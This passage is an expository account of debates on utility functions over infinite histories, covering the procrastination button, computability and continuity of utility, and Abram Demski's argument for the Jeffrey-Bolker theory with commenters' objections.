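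No program can compute the original button function. A program that computes a utility function over infinite histories takes a history and a margin of error, reads as much of the history as it needs, prints a number within that margin of the true utility, and stops. Suppose a program could do this for the button function, and we ran it with a margin of 0.4 on the history with no presses. It would stop at some point, say after 1,000 steps of the history, and print a number no higher than 0.4. If we ran it with the same margin on a history whose only press is at step 5,000, it would read the same first 1,000 steps and print the same number. But that history has a utility of 1, so the number should be at least 0.6.

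A program can compute the discounted function. With a margin of 0.01, it needs to read at most 43 steps. If none of them contains a press, any later press is worth at most 0.9<sup>44</sup>, which is below 0.01, so the program can print 0.

The same reasoning shows that any computable utility function is continuous, so utility can't jump in either direction at a limit. Computability is therefore a stricter requirement than Kosoy's. The agent that must never press has an upper semicontinuous utility function, but no program can compute it, because no finite number of zeros proves that the agent will never press.

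A weaker kind of computation can handle both. A program could print 0 until it reads a press, and print 1 from then on. It changes its answer at most once and eventually gives the right answer for every history, but while it prints 0, nobody knows whether that answer is final. One commenter proposed accepting utility functions that a program can approximate in roughly this way.

### Demski's case against "reductive utility"

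In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski uses a version of the button in which pressing it is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10, but he draws a different lesson. He argues that if this preference is legitimate, a theory of rational agents should allow it, and he thinks the usual picture of a utility function doesn't.

He calls that picture "reductive utility" and gives it three parts:

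- The agent's beliefs are about possible worlds, each of which is more or less a complete physical configuration of the universe.
- A utility function gives each world a number, so nobody who knew all the facts about a world could still be unsure of its utility.
- A program can compute that number as precisely as anyone likes.

Demski had not seen anyone defend this view in writing, and he admits he may be attacking a straw man. But the diamond maximizer's goal, which adds up atom-years over the whole history of the universe, comes close to it.

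Demski objects to starting from the universe instead of from the agent. If the worlds consist of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the utility function has to detect beauty in arrangements of quarks. The agent also has to describe its goal in terms of a physics it may not know yet, which can lead to the ontological crises that de Blanc studied. Demski would give tables and chairs the same status as quarks, because the agent infers both from experience.

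Demski's other objection is to the requirement that utility functions be computable. The usual argument for this requirement is that an agent must be able to calculate its utility function to use it. He replies that the agent needs only an estimate of how good its options are and a way to revise that estimate as it learns more, not the utility of a complete world.

A commenter supports this with the example of a general trying to win a war. The general can't calculate the probability of victory from everything they know, but can still tell that some moves improve it. Demski objects that a program that learns to play Go also relies on quick estimates of unfinished positions, but it learns them from feedback, which requires someone or something to score finished games.

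### Values for events

As an alternative, Demski recommends a theory named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It assigns probabilities and values to events, which are propositions the agent can consider, such as "a friend visits tomorrow". The agent can combine events with "and", "or" and "not". A complete world would be an event with no detail left to add. The theory doesn't require such events to exist, and its axioms assume that one can always divide an event further.

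If an event $E$ can happen in two ways, with $A$ or without it, its value has to be the average of their values, weighted by probability:

$$U(E)=\frac{P(E\wedge A)\,U(E\wedge A)+P(E\wedge\neg A)\,U(E\wedge\neg A)}{P(E)}.$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Suppose your friend visits and stays for dinner with probability 0.2, which you value at 10, or visits and leaves early with probability 0.6, which you value at 2. The value of a visit is then

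$$\frac{0.2\times 10+0.6\times 2}{0.2+0.6}=\frac{3.2}{0.8}=4.$$

You can keep dividing. The dinner might be outdoors, with probability 0.1 and value 12, or indoors, with probability 0.1 and value 8, which again averages to 10. On the reductive view, all these numbers come from the utilities of complete worlds, where the division ends. In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, the division need not end, and the numbers only have to be consistent with one another. They also depend on what you believe. If you learn that dinner and an early departure are equally likely, at 0.4 each, the value of a visit rises to 6.

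To apply this to the button, Demski supposes that an agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing and 2<sup>−(*t*+1)</sup> to pressing at step *t* (1/4 for step 1, 1/8 for step 2 and so on). With the original utilities of 1 and 0, the value of the agent's situation is the probability that it ever presses. This is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one wait, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three. At step 1, waiting is therefore worth 1/3 and pressing is worth 1, so the agent presses without ever having to evaluate an endless history.

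### What the replies establish

One reviewer of Demski's post replied that this calculation is easy only because the probabilities are easy to compute. Suppose instead that someone picks a random program at the start, and the button is pressed at step *n* if the program stops after exactly *n* steps. A computer can calculate the probability of a press at any particular step. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program ever stops, which no program can compute. So valuing events doesn't always turn an uncomputable goal into a manageable one.

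Demski's preferred version of his theory relies on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted yet. It resembles a market in which simple programs bet on statements, and it requires only that none of them can exploit the prices too easily. Utility then becomes another uncertain quantity to estimate, with no underlying function. Demski acknowledges that such an agent could still procrastinate forever when delay brings a real benefit. Under the function that rewards delay, an agent may be certain that it will press at some later step without knowing which. At every step, waiting looks better than pressing, and no finite number of waits proves the agent wrong. It therefore waits forever and gets 0, even though its beliefs are coherent. Demski regards this as an alignment problem, and hopes that people can give such a system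 feedback that makes it press.

The reviewer agreed that a goal shouldn't depend on microscopic physics, but thought a utility function could avoid this too. It could apply to the world as people ordinarily describe it, with physics added later as a more detailed model of how that world changes. The reviewer was also sceptical of goals with jumps, since they can leave an agent without a best policy, and saw no need to study uncomputable utility functions before anyone properly understands the computable ones. Demski replied that he wants to cover every preference that nobody can exploit, to avoid ruling out preferences that people have. Where no best policy exists, he would look for an agent whose loss stays within known limits.

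Other commenters tried to make the button computable by describing the world differently. One suggested using only two possible worlds, "pressed" and "not pressed". Demski answered that an agent observes only whether it has pressed the button today, and two worlds are too few to represent that. He also considered putting an extra bit at the front of each history to show whether a press ever occurs. But the string that begins with this bit set to 1 and continues with zeros forever describes no world, because the first bit indicates a press that never occurs.

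Another objection is that the Jeffrey-Bolker theory can confuse causing something with being a sign of it. The theory treats an action as an event like any other and values it by what the agent would expect on learning that it had happened. If people who skip their medical check-ups are mostly healthy, skipping one is good news, but it doesn't make anyone healthier. Demski called the worry fair. He noted that James Joyce, a leading advocate of the view that agents should consider only what their actions cause, still favours the theory.

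Demski later conceded that his post had not properly argued against utility functions, and had only shown that the reductive view has a plausibly more useful alternative. The alternative is at least as general, since any ordinary combination of probabilities and utilities also assigns consistent values to events. Under Kosoy's conditions, an agent can keep a utility function over whole histories and avoid the basic paradox, but it must give up some goals.

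How large that loss is depends on which goals people have. Commenters offered several that no program can compute. One would rather live in a universe where nothing ever destroys all life, and another imagined utopias that last only until a certain program stops. Both goals jump upwards at the limit, so Kosoy's condition permits them. The first commenter also described a computer that produces one unit of utility if a given program ever stops, however long that takes. This goal violates the condition. Someone objected that such a machine could pay money into an account but not produce utility, because the money would be useless to an owner who had died before the program stopped.
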